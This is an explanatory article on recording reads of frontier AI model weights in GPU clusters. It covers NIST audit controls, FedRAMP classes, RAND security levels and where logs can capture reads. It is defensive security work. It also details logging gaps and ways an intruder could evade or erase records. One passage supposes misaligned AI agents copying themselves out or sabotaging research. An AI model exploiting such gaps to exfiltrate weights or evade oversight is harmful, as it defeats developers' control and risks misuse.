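# Audit logging of access to AI model weights in large GPU clusters

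## Model weights, the clusters that hold them, and what an audit record is for

Audit logging of access to model weights means recording each time a person or program reads the numbers that make up an AI model. Developers of the most capable ("frontier") models have a commercial reason to do this, because the weights are extremely expensive to produce, and a security reason, because malicious people could use some models to do serious harm. Logging is difficult because the weights are in use all day, on thousands of machines at once.

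### What weights are, and why a copy is enough

A language model is a long calculation with a fixed series of steps, called its architecture. Training adjusts the numbers used in those steps. These numbers are the model's weights, or parameters, and they hold everything the model has learned.

The size of a model's weights on disk is the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. Developers of closed models rarely publish parameter counts, so the best public figures come from models that anyone may download. Moonshot's model card for *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) each, or 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits (half a byte).

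Actual file sizes are close to this estimate. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, has 375 billion parameters and takes up 758 gigabytes, almost exactly two bytes per parameter. Files for 4-bit models are somewhat larger than estimated. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at 60.8 GiB for 117 billion parameters, about 12% more than half a byte per parameter. Kimi K3 will also exceed its estimate of 1.4 terabytes, since only part of the model is in 4-bit form.

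The 4-bit version of Kimi K3 is roughly a quarter the size of the 16-bit version, and a thief who took it would apparently lose very little quality. According to NVIDIA, Moonshot used 4-bit weights in training from the supervised fine-tuning stage onward. Feng and Bertoncini (2026), in *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*, an engineering post from the company Applied Compute, compared the 4-bit and 16-bit versions with the 16-bit model they were training and found that both differed from it by about the same amount.

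According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organization RAND (2024), the thief then also needs the model's architecture, which the thief might be able to infer from the structure of the weights, and computers to run the model on. Both are small obstacles compared with training. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while generating a thousand tokens (word fragments) cost less than half a cent. Feng and Bertoncini report that even a very large model, the 4-bit Kimi K3, fits in a single server of NVIDIA B300 chips, though two run it better.

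Someone who steals a model can also strip out its safety training, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights. The US telecommunications agency NTIA notes that a model running on someone else's machines is harder to monitor than one people use through the developer's own service. The developer also cannot recall a stolen copy. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

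### One set of weights, from training to service

A training cluster consists of servers, or nodes, each with ordinary memory and several GPUs (the processors that do the arithmetic). A fast network connects the nodes to each other and to shared storage. Clusters are large. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that a single stage of training a 501-billion-parameter model used about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks.

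No single GPU can hold a model the size of Kimi K3. A B300 has about 270 gigabytes of memory, so the 16-bit weights alone fill at least 21 of them, and each GPU works on its own piece. In Feng and Bertoncini's setup, the servers' ordinary memory also holds a more precise master copy, which the training program updates at every step, so two full sets of the weights exist before anyone has saved a file.

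The job also saves checkpoints, so that a machine failure doesn't force the run to start over. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights during training, usually together with the state of the optimizer, the part of the program that calculates each adjustment to the weights. That extra state makes it much bigger than the finished model. Feng and Bertoncini put a full Kimi K3 checkpoint at around 28 terabytes, or ten bytes per parameter. That would fit a file with two bytes for the working weights, four for the master copy and four for the optimizer's two running averages. Such a file would leave out the four-byte buffer for gradients (the raw corrections that training recomputes at each step), which is also on their list of what training keeps in memory. At the 5 to 6 gigabytes a second that they saw on shared file systems, one save would have taken 75 to 90 minutes, so they rewrote the code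 that saves checkpoints.

Old checkpoints accumulate. *K2-Horizon* comes with 380 checkpoints for six models, including 68 for the largest. If each of those 68 is as big as the finished model, together they take up about 52 terabytes. Any late checkpoint is nearly as useful to a thief as the final version.

When a machine fails, the job resumes from a checkpoint, which may be held in another machine's memory instead of on disk. *FailBench* (2026) compares eight ways to survive such crashes. In one, each worker copies the latest checkpoint into another machine's memory. A second method copies the full model and optimizer state to a different machine at every training step. These live in-memory copies of the weights are called replicas. Recovery from a replica can bypass the file system, so a log of opened files would not record that a complete copy of the weights had crossed the network.

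Evaluators also load a checkpoint to test it, and researchers load one to fine-tune it or study its inner workings. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard from a cross-industry task force, lists training, inference (running the model), fine-tuning and interpretability research as the systems that need direct access to weights. RAND's list of places to protect also includes copies that a customer runs on its own premises, where the developer may be unable to see the logs.

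Reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and is scored on them, also produces a steady flow of weight transfers. One group of machines runs the model on the tasks and another updates its weights, so the second group must keep sending new weights to the first. *WeightBridge* (2026) describes a software library that can make these transfers in the background while training continues. Feng and Bertoncini completed 50 training steps within a day. If new weights go out after every step, a copy of the model crosses the network about every half hour.

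Once the model is in service, each group of machines that answers users needs its own copy and reloads it after a restart. If a developer served a model like Kimi K3 from a hypothetical 1,000 separate servers, a software update that restarted all of them would cause at least 1.4 petabytes of legitimate reads. The only human action would be approving the update.

A weight read is any event in which a person, program or device obtains some or all of the weights from storage, memory or a network. In a working cluster these reads happen constantly, and machines cause nearly all of them. An alert on every read would therefore go off all day, whereas an alert on every opening of a sealed personnel file would be manageable and useful. A stolen copy may also leave the storage servers in the same pieces, and over the same links, as a legitimate one.

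RAND expects the size of the weights to make theft easier to notice, and notes that most uses don't require a person to have free read access to the full set. A developer that routed its staff through restricted interfaces could make direct human reads rare again, and therefore suspicious. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how far to restrict access. Some insisted that the number of authorized people must drop to roughly the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. In May 2025 Thiergart said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops. A log that covers only the cluster would not record what happens to those copies.

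### What an audit record is for

An audit record is a stored entry of what happened, when, where, from what source, with what outcome and by whom. The US standards institute NIST requires roughly this content in its catalogue of security controls. For example, a record might show that at 03:12, on storage server 14, job 8821 successfully read 350 gigabytes of a checkpoint while running on node 206 under an engineer's account. Developers can use these records to deter insiders, raise alarms and reconstruct events.

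Audit records deter only people who know the records exist and believe someone reviews them. RAND therefore lists employees' awareness of monitoring as a separate security measure. This awareness probably does little to deter an outsider using a stolen password, because the log would show someone else's name.

To serve as an alarm, a log entry has to reach a person or program that can recognize the access as improper while the weights are still inside the developer's network. This is the use that could prevent a loss, but it is also the hardest because a single read looks ordinary.

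Reconstructing a theft afterward is less ambitious and more dependable. The developer needs to know which model the thief took, whether the copy was complete, which account or job read it, and whether the same route is still open. The developer can't get the weights back this way, but can work out which credentials to cancel and whom to warn. However, RAND notes that most of the persistent, well-resourced intrusions that security teams worry about last for years before anyone discovers them, so a developer that deletes its logs after 90 days may well have no record of the theft.

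### Whose reads matter

The usefulness of an audit record depends a good deal on who caused the read. If an outsider tricks an employee out of a password and uses it to read the weights, the entry will list the correct account but wrongly identify the employee as the reader.

An employee who steals weights poses the opposite problem, since the audit record has the right name but the access may be within the rules. RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. Thiergart gave the example of an engineer who left Google with over 500 documents on chip design.

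System administrators have more power than other insiders because they look after the storage servers, and perhaps the logging system as well. An administrator may be able to read a disk directly, bypassing the software that writes the records, or delete the records later.

A compromised job is a program that the developer meant to load the weights but that also contains an attacker's code, perhaps from a tampered open-source package. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study on protecting research ideas rather than weights, found that experts rated software supply chain attacks as highly feasible even for weak attackers.

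The newest case is an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on the developer's own systems. Thiergart and colleagues treat misaligned or compromised models as a distinct form of insider threat, because such a model might try to sabotage research or copy itself to outside systems. Their draft does not yet contain any measures specific to that threat. A person usually starts the agent, so a log entry that names only that person does not show whether the person or the agent chose to read the file.

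RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, grade a system by the strongest attacker it can be expected to stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the rough staffing and budgets behind each level:

- SL1 can likely stop amateurs, meaning about one person with some skill, several days and up to $1,000.
- SL2 can likely stop most opportunistic attacks by professionals, such as one capable hacker with several weeks and up to $10,000.
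- SL3 can likely stop criminal syndicates of about ten experienced people with several months and up to $1 million, and also insiders, who have far less money but start with access.
- SL4 can likely stop most standard operations by leading state hacking groups, each comparable to 100 specialists with a year, up to $10 million and the resources of a state.
- SL5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states, comparable to 1,000 people with years to spend and up to $1 billion.

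The threat model for SL2 excludes insiders, so a developer at that level does not claim to stop a dishonest employee or administrator. AI agents do not obviously fit on a scale measured in people and dollars. The only estimate of where developers stand is informal. Thiergart guessed in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with some much lower, and she stressed that none of this is public. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5.

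RAND's measures already include an access log at SL1, so having one proves little. A log's usefulness against a real theft depends on whether it recorded the read, whether it identifies who made the read, whether it can be trusted when the thief may have been able to change it, and whether anyone acted on it in time.

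## What the NIST audit controls require and what they leave open

The main US reference for audit logging is NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53). Its audit controls cover records from creation to deletion, but they leave most specific decisions to the organization that adopts them, including whether to log successful reads. A developer could therefore comply and still be unable to reconstruct a theft of its weights.

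### How the catalogue works

SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security measures, called controls, grouped into families such as access control and incident response. The audit and accountability (AU) family runs from AU-1 to AU-16. Many controls have numbered enhancements that strengthen them. For example, AU-9 requires an organization to protect its logs, and the enhancement AU-9(3) requires it to use cryptography to do so. FedRAMP is the US government program that certifies cloud services for federal agencies. Its *Audit and Accountability (AU)* counts 56 controls and enhancements now in force in this family.

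Many of the controls contain parameters, which are blanks for the organization to fill in. AU-11, for example, requires an organization to keep its audit records for an "organization-defined time period". A company can comply with a period of 30 days or ten years, provided the period matches its retention policy and any rules that bind it.

Organizations need only part of the catalogue. A federal agency first rates how much harm would follow if its system failed or leaked, then starts from the matching baseline, a preselected set of controls for low, moderate or high impact. The high baseline is for systems whose compromise would do severe or catastrophic harm, which makes it the natural starting point for a store of frontier weights. An overlay then adapts a baseline to one kind of system by adding controls, removing them or filling in values they leave unspecified. Federal agencies must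 follow this process, while private AI developers do so by choice or because a customer's contract requires it.

The FedRAMP certification program sets few of the values that NIST leaves open. In the AU family, its *Rev5 Control Guidance* sets values for only two controls, AU-10 and AU-12. Cloud providers still choose which events they log, how often they review the logs and how long they keep them.

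### Which reads produce a record

AU-2 requires an organization to list the types of events its system can log and choose which to log. The organization must also consult the other teams that need the records, explain why its choice is adequate for investigating incidents, and revisit the choice from time to time.

NIST uses file access as its example of an event an organization might not log. A system may need to be able to log every file access, successful or not, but the organization may turn that logging on only in specific circumstances because it could slow the system down. This is sensible for an office file server, but on a weight store the log might then include an engineer's password change and omit the same engineer copying the model. NIST's other examples of events worth logging include failed logons, failed accesses and the use of administrative privileges, none of which would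 occur if an engineer stole weights using ordinary, valid credentials.

The required explanation is the best safeguard against a bad choice of what to log. A developer that didn't log successful weight reads would have to explain how it could investigate a theft without those records, which would be hard to do convincingly. The explanation only helps if a competent assessor reads it and has the power to reject it.

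AU-12 requires the system to produce the records on the components the organization names. If a developer names its storage servers but not its GPU nodes, it will have no record of replicas sent from node to node. FedRAMP sets this list to all components "where audit capability is deployed/available", which excludes any component that cannot produce audit records, even if the full weights pass through it every half hour.

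NIST notes that systems can produce audit records at many levels, down to single network packets. It also says organizations should consider logging the individual steps of a distributed process, which would cover loading one model onto many GPUs.

The high baseline includes two enhancements to AU-12. AU-12(1) requires the system to combine records from different components into one trail in time order. AU-12(3) requires that named people be able to change, within a set time, what the system logs. A security team could then log more when it suspects an intrusion. The same people could also log less, so a developer would want a record of every change to the log settings.

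### What a record contains and when it says the read happened

AU-3 requires an audit record to contain six elements, including what happened and who was involved, but the amount of data read is not one of them. A record could therefore comply with AU-3 without showing whether a job read a few kilobytes from the start of a checkpoint or copied all of it.

AU-3(1), which is in FedRAMP's moderate and high baselines, requires audit records to include additional information that the organization chooses. For access to model weights, a developer could include the number of bytes transferred, the checkpoint version and the job ID. NIST advises organizations to limit these additions, because unnecessary details can mislead investigators or make important ones harder to find.

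To identify who was involved in an event, NIST accepts either a user or a process identifier, so a record that names only the training software's account could be enough. If fifty engineers can submit jobs through that account, the record only narrows the search to those fifty. NIST suggests using AU-3(1) to record the individual identities behind group accounts, but doesn't require it.

Privacy rules can further reduce the detail in audit records. The enhancement AU-3(3) limits the personal information in them to the items identified in a privacy assessment. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which publishes its own version of these controls, advises organizations to remove personal information from logs when it isn't necessary for their reports. The identity of whoever read the weights is usually the most important item in a weight-access log, so a developer should resolve the conflict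 between recording it and limiting personal information before an incident.

AU-8 requires audit time stamps to use Coordinated Universal Time or state their offset from it, and lets the organization decide how precise they should be. NIST's examples are clocks that agree to within hundreds or tens of milliseconds. Precision matters because investigators often have to match a storage server's record of a read with the scheduler's record of which job was running. If the two clocks differ by three seconds and one job replaced another on the node in that time, investigators may attribute the read to the wrong job.

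The catalogue covers clock synchronization in a separate control, SC-45, in the communications family. SC-45 is not in the high baseline, according to grokify's *SC*, an unofficial copy of the list. AU-12(1) still requires an organization that uses the high baseline to correlate records from different components by time, but the organization has to work out for itself that this requires synchronized clocks.

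### When the log fills up or fails

AU-4 requires enough storage for the records the organization has decided to keep. AU-5 applies when logging fails, whether from full storage or a software or hardware fault. The organization must alert someone within a time it chooses, then take any further action it has chosen.

Those further actions can be weak. NIST lists overwriting the oldest records, shutting down the system, and stopping the production of records, and says an organization may decide to do nothing beyond the alert. A developer could therefore comply even if its weight store served reads for a whole weekend without logging any of them. An intruder who knew this might cause the logging failure on purpose, for instance by producing enough harmless events to fill the storage.

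The high baseline requires faster warnings but not a stronger response. AU-5(1) adds a warning when storage reaches a chosen percentage of capacity, and AU-5(2) adds real-time alerts for the failures the organization selects. NIST defines real time as seconds or less.

Under the optional enhancement AU-5(3), the system delays or rejects network traffic if logging cannot keep up. This protects the log, but on a weight store it would also slow down an unusually large transfer. AU-5(5), also optional, provides a backup logging system. Whether a developer can practically stop work when logging fails depends largely on how many records its cluster produces.

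### Protecting the records and proving who acted

Under AU-9, an organization must protect its logs and logging tools from unauthorized access, modification and deletion, and alert someone if it detects any of these. The control doesn't cover authorized deletion, and a storage administrator may have permission to delete old logs.

Three enhancements in the high baseline help protect audit records. AU-9(4) lets only a subset of privileged users manage logging. NIST explains that privileged users who are subject to an audit could otherwise block it or alter the records. AU-9(2) puts the records on a physically different system, so an intruder who takes over the storage server doesn't automatically control them too. AU-9(3) adds cryptographic protection such as signed hashes, which are short codes that no longer match if someone changes a record.

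AU-9(2) lets each organization decide how often to move audit records to a separate system. At 5 gigabytes a second, the lower speed that Feng and Bertoncini saw on shared file systems, reading all 1.4 terabytes of the 4-bit Kimi K3 takes less than five minutes. If a server transfers its logs once an hour, an intruder who controls it could read the whole model and erase the records before the next transfer. With a delay of one second, the intruder would have to disable logging before the first read, and the resulting gap in the logs might raise an alarm.

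AU-10, non-repudiation, requires "irrefutable evidence" that an individual, or a process acting for one, performed certain actions. NIST suggests digital signatures and message receipts. A job could sign each request for weights with its own cryptographic key, which would make it hard for the job's owner to deny the request later. A stolen key would defeat this, because the thief could sign requests as the job.

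The organization also chooses which actions AU-10 covers. FedRAMP requires at least adding, modifying, deleting, approving, sending and receiving data, but doesn't name reading. A job that loads weights is arguably "receiving" them, but a developer would do better to add weight reads to its own list.

### Reviewing the records and keeping them

AU-6 requires the organization to review the records for inappropriate or unusual activity and report what it finds. The organization decides how often to do this and what counts as unusual. FedRAMP specifies neither, though it treats the review as a form of vulnerability detection, which has its own rules.

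Several AU-6 enhancements suit a weight store well. AU-6(3), which is in FedRAMP's moderate and high baselines, requires the organization to compare records held in different places, such as the storage servers and the job scheduler. AU-6(6) requires it to check audit records against physical access records. If someone's account read a checkpoint from a workstation inside a locked room while badge records showed them outside the building, someone else is probably using either the badge or the account. This check is much less useful for jobs that engineers submit remotely.

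AU-7 requires tools that sort and summarize records on demand without changing the content or order of the original records. An investigator might start with a summary of the bytes each job read per day, then pull the original records for a job that stands out.

AU-11 requires organizations to retain audit records for a period they set themselves. NIST recognizes that records may have to last for years. The enhancement AU-11(1) requires measures to keep old records retrievable, such as converting them to newer formats or keeping a machine that can still read them. No FedRAMP baseline includes it. RAND warns that serious intrusions often go unnoticed for years, which is a good argument for both a long retention period and periodic tests that old records still open.

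### Filling in the blanks for a weight store

The table shows how a developer might apply these controls to a store of frontier weights. The values are illustrative. NIST did not write them, and no developer has published them. Where the basic control has no blank to fill in, the table uses an enhancement.

| Control | What the developer must decide | Illustrative value for a weight store |
|---|---|---|
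| AU-2 | Which events to log | Every read, copy or export of weights, successful or not; every release of a decryption key; every change to read permissions |
| AU-12 | Which components produce records | Storage servers, GPU nodes, the key service and every gateway out of the cluster |
| AU-3(1) | What extra information to include | Job number, checkpoint version, bytes read, and the person or AI agent that started the job |
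| AU-8 | How precise time stamps must be | 10 milliseconds, in Coordinated Universal Time |
| AU-4 | How much log storage to provide | Five years of records at the busiest month's rate |
| AU-5 | Whom to alert if logging fails, how fast, and what else to do | The security engineer on call, within one minute; the store refuses new weight reads, but running jobs continue |
| AU-9 | Whom to alert about tampering | The head of security and one person outside the infrastructure team |
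| AU-10 | Which actions need proof of who performed them | Requesting weights, approving an export, changing read permissions |
| AU-6 | How often to review, and what to look for | Continuous automated checks and a daily human review; reads with no matching job, or by a machine outside the cluster |
| AU-7(1) | Which fields investigators can search | Person, job, node, checkpoint, time and bytes read |
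| AU-11 | How long to keep records | Five years |

A less careful developer could fill in every blank in these controls by choosing to log only failed reads, review the log every three months, overwrite the oldest records when the disk fills up and delete everything after 30 days. An assessor ought to object to the developer's explanation, required by AU-2, for logging only failed reads, but little in the text of these controls rules out the other three choices. When a developer says that it follows the AU controls, a customer or regulator should therefore ask which values it chose.

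### What the high baseline leaves out

Even with every blank filled in well, the high baseline lacks four measures that would matter in a theft of weights.

Under AU-9(1), an organization writes its audit trail to write-once media, whose hardware prevents later changes. NIST gives recordable CDs, DVDs and Blu-ray discs as examples, and excludes media with a write-protect switch that someone could turn off. A cloud service that blocks deletion through software probably wouldn't qualify either, though it offers much of the same benefit. AU-9(1) doesn't protect a record before it reaches the audit trail, so an intruder on the server that created it could still intercept it.

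Another omission is dual authorization, AU-9(5). It requires two people to approve deleting or moving logs, so a dishonest administrator would need an accomplice. NIST suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder.

AU-5(4) requires a system to shut down fully or partly, or to switch to a degraded mode with limited functions, if logging fails and no backup logging system exists. In degraded mode, a weight store could let running jobs continue but block new exports. Without AU-5(4), an attacker who disables the log can keep reading the weights.

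AU-14 covers recording entire user sessions, including keystrokes and file transfers. NIST warns that this can slow systems down and invade people's privacy, and expects organizations to use it in defined situations, such as when they suspect a particular person. Both concerns matter less if few people can read the weights directly. A developer that had reduced that group to a few dozen could record all their sessions with little slowdown or intrusion on privacy, provided it told them.

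FedRAMP's strictest certification class, Class D, has the same four gaps. These classes have replaced the program's old tiers. FedRAMP (2026) describes Class B as an updated version of Low and Class C as the replacement for Moderate, and a table in Mondaq's *Leveling Up* matches Class D with High. Class D includes 27 of the 56 AU entries, compared with 16 for Class C and 10 for Class B.

However, FedRAMP says a class shows how much evidence a provider has agreed to share with its government customers. It doesn't measure security, and FedRAMP tells agencies not to treat classes as one-for-one replacements for impact levels. A developer could have excellent security and still hold a low class because it didn't want the extra reporting. Class D is not yet generally available through 20x, FedRAMP's newer route to certification. FedRAMP plans a pilot for the first half of fiscal 2027, which began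 this month.

The Defense Department requires more for its own cloud services. It uses numbered Impact Levels. Level 5 covers the more sensitive unclassified information, and Level 6 covers classified information up to Secret. The comparison below takes its Impact Level information from myctrl.tools' *AU Audit and Accountability*, an unofficial reference.

| Measure | Class D | Impact Level 5 | Impact Level 6 |
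|---|---|---|---|
| AU-9(1), write-once media | No | No | No |
| AU-5(4), shutdown if logging fails | No | No | No |
| AU-9(5), two people to delete or move logs | No | Yes | Yes |
| AU-14, session audit | No | Yes | Yes |
| AU-9(6), read-only access to logs | No | Yes | Yes |
| AU-16, logging across organizations | No | Yes | Yes |
| AU-6(8), full-text analysis of privileged commands | No | No | Yes |
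| AU-6(9), comparison with nontechnical records | No | No | Yes |

AU-16 matters to any developer that rents its cluster. NIST notes that when a request passes from one organization to another, often only the first system records who made it, while the second records just that the requester had permission. A cloud provider's storage log might therefore show that the developer's account read a checkpoint, but only the developer could identify the employee responsible. An investigator would need both logs, and Level 5 adds an agreement to share them.

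AU-6(8) is a good defense against administrators because it requires a separate system to analyze the full text of their commands, not just the commands' names. The full text might show that an administrator copied a checkpoint to a portable drive, when the name would show only that they ran the standard copy program.

AU-6(9) calls for comparing audit records with information such as past policy violations. NIST says that this generally happens only once someone is under suspicion, and that the organization should get legal advice first.

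RAND's scale introduces some of these measures at much lower levels. At SL2, which is meant to stop opportunistic professionals, RAND asks for logs in a "write-but-no-edit system". This resembles the write-once storage missing from the high baseline and from both of the Defense Department's levels, although software could presumably meet RAND's requirement. A developer that implemented exactly the controls in NIST's high baseline could therefore fall short of SL2 on preventing log edits, while exceeding it in other areas. At SL4, RAND adds hardware protection for the logs and automated searches for anomalies in them.

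Standards written for AI don't yet settle what the NIST controls leave open. Version 0.1 of the SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues has 43 controls in ten families, fewer than the 56 entries in NIST's AU family alone, so it can't cover logging in similar detail. NIST is drafting overlays for AI systems, but its January 2026 outline assumes a moderate baseline. If that baseline resembles FedRAMP's Class C, it omits separate storage for logs, cryptographic protection of logs and non-repudiation, and the overlay would have to add them.

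### Noticing a theft while it is happening

The AU controls are mostly for investigating events after they happen. AU-2, AU-7 and AU-11 all list "after-the-fact investigations" as a purpose. The family also includes some live measures, but their uses are narrow. The real-time alerts in AU-5(2) cover failures of the logging system, and the alert in AU-9 covers tampering with the logs. AU-14(3) lets authorized staff watch a user's session as it happens, but only after someone has decided which user to watch.

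NIST moved automated security alerts from the AU family, where they were AU-6(2), to SI-4, the system monitoring control. Under SI-4(2), an organization uses automated tools to analyze events in near real time, and under SI-4(12) it sends automatic alerts about activities it has listed in advance. Both are in the high baseline, according to grokify's *SI*. A developer that wants an alarm when a laptop reads a checkpoint has to put that event on its SI-4(12) list, because logging the read under AU-2 would only leave a record for someone to find later.

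Another SI-4 enhancement, SI-4(18), covers the transfer itself by requiring analysis of outbound traffic for covert exfiltration. It is missing from NIST's high baseline, but FedRAMP's *System and Information Integrity (SI)* includes it in Classes C and D. Class D also includes SI-4(20), which requires extra monitoring of privileged users. No class includes SI-4(7), which requires the system to respond automatically to suspicious events, or SI-4(9), which requires the organization to test its monitoring tools.

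IR-4 covers how people respond to an alert. Its enhancements include automatically disabling a system and handling insider threats. FedRAMP has also proposed deadlines for reporting incidents. For Class D, these range from 15 minutes to one hour depending on the incident's impact, according to Mondaq. The deadlines would get the news to customers quickly, but only once someone has noticed the theft.

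SC-7(10) is the control that comes closest to keeping the weights from leaving. Cloudaware's *SC-7(10) Prevent Exfiltration (H)* reproduces the text, which requires an organization to prevent the exfiltration of information and to run exfiltration tests at intervals it chooses. The text doesn't specify a method of prevention, so the developer has to choose one, such as an egress limit. Cloudaware lists the control under FedRAMP High, but it does not appear in grokify's copy of NIST's own high baseline. A developer that follows only that baseline would have to keep detailed records of its systems, but would not have to adopt the one control that explicitly requires it to stop data from leaving.

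## Where in a cluster a read of the weights can be recorded

When a job loads a model, the weights pass through storage servers, operating systems and network links. Most of these are observation points, meaning components that can produce an audit record of a weight read. Each kind of record misses some ways of obtaining the weights, and several are off by default, so a developer needs to combine observation points.

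### How a job loads a model

Suppose an engineer wants to test a checkpoint of 1.4 terabytes. Job 8821, from the earlier example, runs on four nodes, and each node reads 350 gigabytes. In a cluster that encrypts its weights, the load might go like this:

1. The engineer submits the job, and the scheduler (the program that assigns jobs to machines) starts it on four nodes.
2. The job obtains a credential, a temporary digital pass that tells other services which account it runs under.
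3. The job presents the credential to a key service, which releases the key that decrypts the checkpoint.
4. The storage servers send the encrypted file.
5. The operating system on each node passes the data to the loading program, which decrypts it.
6. The program copies the weights into the memory of the GPUs.
7. The GPUs send pieces of the model to each other over the cluster network.

The early steps are the easiest to log because each requires a program to make a request that some service grants or refuses. Once the weights are in GPU memory, a program can read them without making such a request.

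### The scheduler and the credential

The scheduler's records list who submitted a job, which nodes it used, and when it started and ended. Most developers will have these records anyway, because they need them to divide GPU time between teams. The records show that a job could have read a checkpoint, but not that it did. The command that started the job may name one checkpoint while the program opens another. An engineer who logs in to a node directly, without submitting a job, doesn't appear in these records.

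The service that issues credentials can record which account received one and when it expires, but not what the holder does with it. If malicious code inside a job copies the credential, an attacker can use it from another machine until it expires. Only the service that accepts the credential can record where each request came from.

Both kinds of record are most useful for explaining entries in other logs, such as a storage log that contains only the address of node 206.

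### Why key release is a good place to log

A common way to encrypt a large file, such as a model checkpoint, is to encrypt the file with one key and then encrypt that key with a second key that never leaves the key service. To read the checkpoint, a job sends the encrypted key to the service, which checks the job's credential, decrypts the key and returns it. The service can record the time, the account, which key was requested and whether the request succeeded.

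One such request can unlock all 1.4 terabytes, so a key log contains far fewer entries than a log of storage requests. The key log is also hard to avoid. A storage administrator who copies the file straight off the disks, or a burglar who takes a backup drive, bypasses the storage software's log but gets only encrypted data. Either of them still needs the key, and requesting it creates a record.

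A developer that meets RAND's SL2 should already have the equipment to log key use. At that level, RAND asks for 256-bit encryption of stored weights, decryption keys that require authentication, and a key management system that holds all the keys. RAND doesn't specify how many keys to use, but the number greatly affects how precise the log is. If every checkpoint has its own key, the log shows which checkpoint a job unlocked, but if one key covers the whole store, the log shows only that the job could have read something in it.

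A key log doesn't record what happens after the key is released. Once job 8821 has the key in memory, it can decrypt the file repeatedly, pass the key to another program, or save a decrypted copy that can be read without a key. A job that runs for three weeks may request its key only at the start, so a thief who takes over the job in the second week creates no new log entry.

The key log is also less informative if the storage service decrypts the weights. Many storage services can decrypt files on their own servers and send readable data to anyone with permission. The service then requests the key itself, perhaps once for many readers, so the key log may not have an entry for each job. A developer that wants to rely on key release should have the job decrypt the weights, as in the steps above.

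Logging of key use may also be off. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*, logs of access to customers' data are off by default for every Google Cloud service except BigQuery, its database product. A developer that uses a cloud key service should check that the service records successful decryptions as well as changes to the keys.

Better hardware could make key records more informative. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) to support remote attestation. When the chip starts up, it measures its own firmware and signs the result with a key built into the hardware. Another machine can then verify the chip's identity and state without trusting the server that the chip sits in. The draft suggests doing this check before sending sensitive data to an accelerator. A key service could run the same check before releasing a key,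 and a thief using a stolen credential on an ordinary laptop would fail it. If the service also stored the proof in its log, the log would identify the hardware as well as the account.

RAND's SL4 measures add confidential computing, in which a protected area of the chip handles data that the rest of the machine can't read. The protected area generates the weights' key and never releases it, and it runs only audited, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's responses. This is much safer, but there is no key release to log, so the developer would instead need to record which code each protected area ran and how the weights got into it.

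Current chips do not fully support this design. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depend on a protected area in the server's main processor to isolate memory and verify code, and that commercial products do not claim to resist physical attacks. They also warn of composition attacks, in which an attacker extracts data by combining operations that are each authorized. A log of such an attack would contain only approved operations.

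### Object storage

Cloud providers usually offer object storage, where each file is an object that programs fetch with a web request. Every fetch goes through the provider's service, which can record it in detail. The two providers below leave this logging off by default.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, distinguishes management events, such as creating or deleting a storage container (a "bucket"), from data events, such as reading an object. Its logging service, CloudTrail, records management events by default and data events only on request, for an extra charge. AWS's security guidance *WKLD.07* advises customers to turn on data events for any bucket with sensitive data. AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events* states that data events never appear in CloudTrail's built-in event history. An investigator who checked that history after a theft would therefore find no object reads, even if some had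 occurred.

AWS's *Logging data events* explains that customers must turn on data events separately for each type of resource. These types include ordinary buckets, the "directory buckets" of a faster storage class, and blocks of disk snapshots, which are saved copies of a virtual machine's disk. If a node once held a checkpoint on its disk, someone could recover the weights from a snapshot of that disk, and a log of bucket reads would not include it. AWS's *Amazon S3 Express One Zone now supports logging of all events* announced data events for the faster storage class in July 2024. Before then, CloudTrail covered only actions on whole directory buckets.

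Customers can also limit the log to particular buckets, folders or operations. In one of AWS's examples, a customer logs only writes to a single folder of images. The same setting on a weight store would record each checkpoint being saved but no downloads. In another example, CloudTrail records an upload to the bucket the customer chose but not an upload to a second bucket. A checkpoint that a researcher copied into a new bucket could fall outside the log in the same way.

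Google Cloud divides its logs similarly. Customers can't disable its Admin Activity logs, which cover changes to settings and permissions. Its Data Access logs, which cover reads, are off by default because they can become very large. The operations they cover include fetching, listing and copying objects, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage*.

A thief with the right permissions can tell the storage service to copy a checkpoint directly into another bucket. The data never reaches the developer's nodes, so the operating system and the cluster network can't record the transfer. Google Cloud logs two entries for a copy, one for the read and one for the write. For one type of copy, called a rewrite, the read entry also names the destination bucket. That may be the most useful field in the record, because it shows whether the copy went to a bucket the developer doesn't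 recognize.

Google Cloud also lists exceptions that would matter in a theft. If someone makes a checkpoint public, the audit log doesn't record who downloads it. The always-on log should at least contain the change of permission, unless the person set the object's permissions when creating it. If a signed-in user downloads an object through a browser, but outside Google Cloud's console, the record leaves out the user's email address and network address, so an investigator would learn when someone took the checkpoint but not who. Google Cloud suggests a separate type of log, called usage logs, for cases like these.

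Even a complete object log covers only requests to the storage service. If node 206 keeps a local copy of the checkpoint to speed up the next load, programs on that node can read it again without making another request.

### Parallel file systems

Many training clusters use a parallel file system, such as Lustre or IBM Storage Scale, which spreads each file over many servers so that thousands of GPUs can read it at once. Lustre can record file operations in a changelog, and Storage Scale can record them through file audit logging. An administrator has to set up either one, and should confirm that it records when a file is opened only for reading. Backups and file synchronization mainly need a record of changes, so a log set up for those purposes may leave out reads.

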